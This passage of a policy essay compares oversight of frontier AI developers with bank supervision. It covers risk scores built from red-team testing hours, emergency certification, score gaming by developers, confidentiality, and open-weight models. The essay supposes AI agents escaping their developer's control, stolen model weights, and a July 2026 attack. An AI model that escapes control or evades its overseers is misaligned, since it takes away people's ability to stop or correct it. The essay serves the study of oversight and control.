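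Another score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. In his illustration, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, and an hour with only the public interface counts for a fifth. So 1,000 hours by fully independent testers using the public interface would count as 200, less than 300 hours by equally independent testers with full access. The last score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Poor scores would lead to tighter controls, such as more isolation from networks or extra audits.

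The proposal addresses the weakest part of the systemic-risk finding at Wachovia, where nobody had studied how one failure would affect others. Mehta's coordinator would compare developers, looking for signs such as the same jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its safety rules) working on two companies' systems. The scheme is still only a design. He calls its weights placeholders, admits that nobody yet collects the measurements needed to track connections between companies, and notes that neither American agency can legally demand reports. He wants to begin with a voluntary pilot and exercises.

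### How AI developers differ from banks

All three proposals borrow from banking, but Mehta himself identifies several limits to the comparison that matter in an emergency. A bank's accounts have to balance, so an auditor can check them, but an AI developer has no equivalent figure for capability. Investors constantly reprice a bank's shares and debt, and officials saw warning signs about Wachovia in those prices, but no market prices the risk that a model escapes control. AI capability cycles take weeks to a few quarters, while credit cycles take years.

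The most serious difference is that money can repair much of the damage from a bank run, as it did for SVB's depositors, but no agency can resolve an AI emergency by lending money. If somebody copies a model's weights, no order can reliably recover every copy.

Bank officials also benefit from a pause, because much of the financial system closes for the weekend. They prefer to act between Friday evening and the opening of Asian markets on Sunday evening, and in March 2023 an official could take two days to reach a finding with little harm. AI agents keep working through the weekend. The main attack on Hugging Face, in July 2026, began on a Saturday, and a finding that took two days would have come after most of the attack.

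Other differences make AI easier to oversee. There are thousands of American banks but only a handful of frontier AI developers. Unlike depositors in a bank run, agents leave written records of their actions and often of their reasoning. A developer can also stop its agents if it still controls them, whereas a bank cannot stop its depositors.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that nobody agrees on how to measure an AI system's danger, so a government that built scores, tiers and ratios might appear rigorous while learning little. Mehta raises this objection to his own scheme and replies that the scores are tools to test and correct in exercises. That is reasonable for a pilot, but officials should not certify an emergency based on an untested score. Even an established measure can mislead, since the run on SVB far exceeded the outflows assumed in its liquidity ratio. Officials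 would do better to rely on plain facts, such as how many agents are running, what they have broken into and whether the developer can stop them.

Developers might also adjust the figures to look safer, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. International bank rules now limit the benefit. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its own model can't bring that below $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests an equivalent for AI: developers would publish their own score next to one from a standard table, so that officials could question the gap. This would not catch a developer that left something out of both scores.

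A shortage of expertise may be harder to overcome. Governments can't match AI companies' salaries, and the FDIC struggled to fill even bank examiners' posts in New York. Wills thinks agencies can attract good people by offering public service and real decisions to make, and Bennett's small teams would at least need fewer of them. Training is also a problem, because bank examiners spend years learning established methods and AI safety has few to teach. The government would probably have to accept smaller teams than it wants and give them AI tools to search the logs, though such tools made mistakes in the investigation of the July attack.

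Collecting developers' secrets in one place would create a target for thieves and foreign governments, a risk Wills acknowledges. Bennett would have supervisors study sensitive material on the developer's premises and never remove a copy of the weights. Mehta would keep weights, user data and commercially sensitive details out of the reports altogether. The table leaves logs and the list of weight copies with the developer for the same reason, since a list of where every copy of a powerful model is stored would be very useful to someone planning to steal one. Officials would then depend on the developer to hand over the list during the emergency, so they would need to practise asking for it.

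Mehta warns that officials could misuse safety reports to watch companies' capabilities, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, or punish those that fell out of political favour. He suggests laws that limit how officials may use the data, an oversight board, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them. These protections matter more for an emergency certification, because officials would make it quickly and partly in secret. A rule like the one for banks, which requires two separate boards to recommend action before a cabinet member decides, would make abuse harder, but only if the President could not replace the board members.

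Closer supervision can worsen capture, and AI companies could tempt supervisors with much higher salaries. Wills lists remedies from banking, such as rotating supervisors, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, comparing the same issue across companies, and appointing somebody to argue the opposite case. Rotation loses knowledge that officials need in an emergency, but having the old and new supervisors overlap for a few months would reduce the loss.

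Perhaps the most worrying objection is that developers would become less candid. Long-Term Capital Management and AIG approached officials hoping for help, but an AI developer that reported a dangerous model might get a shutdown order. Its staff might therefore put fewer doubts in writing or set the monitoring system to raise fewer alerts. Confidentiality partly addresses this problem. The California Legislature has already exempted incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and employees' warnings from the state's public records law. Bennett points out that supervisors and companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a company caught hiding something can expect deeper and more expensive investigations.

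A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of frontier AI, would reportedly add civil penalties for near misses. Penalties for failing to report a near miss would give companies a reason to look for them, while penalties for the near miss itself would give companies a reason not to. Officials could also offer help in return for reports, such as tracing escaped agents or warning the owners of affected systems. Kolt and Brass argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that better information about new risks would help developers as well as policymakers, which gives an honest company some reason to take part. None of this would persuade a company that expected to lose its main product as a result of reporting.

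Foreign developers may not be subject to any of these duties. A government can require a foreign company to report as a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that safe development probably requires some direct regulation of foreign AI companies, and that a well-written national law can also influence practice abroad. Mehta hopes that governments will recognise one another's supervision, as bank regulators do. But a developer that sells nothing in a country and uses its best model only at home has no duties to that country's officials. For such a model, the file would contain only what foreign governments and intelligence agencies chose to share.

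Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the original developer has no logs of what other people's copies are doing and cannot switch them off. California's report acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable models already running on outside servers. Much of the table would therefore be blank, but officials could test the model themselves without asking permission. Their emergency measures might instead consist of warning hospitals and utilities, speeding up software repairs, and asking cloud companies to look for copies behaving dangerously. A general ban on running the model could also hurt defenders, since Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July attack.
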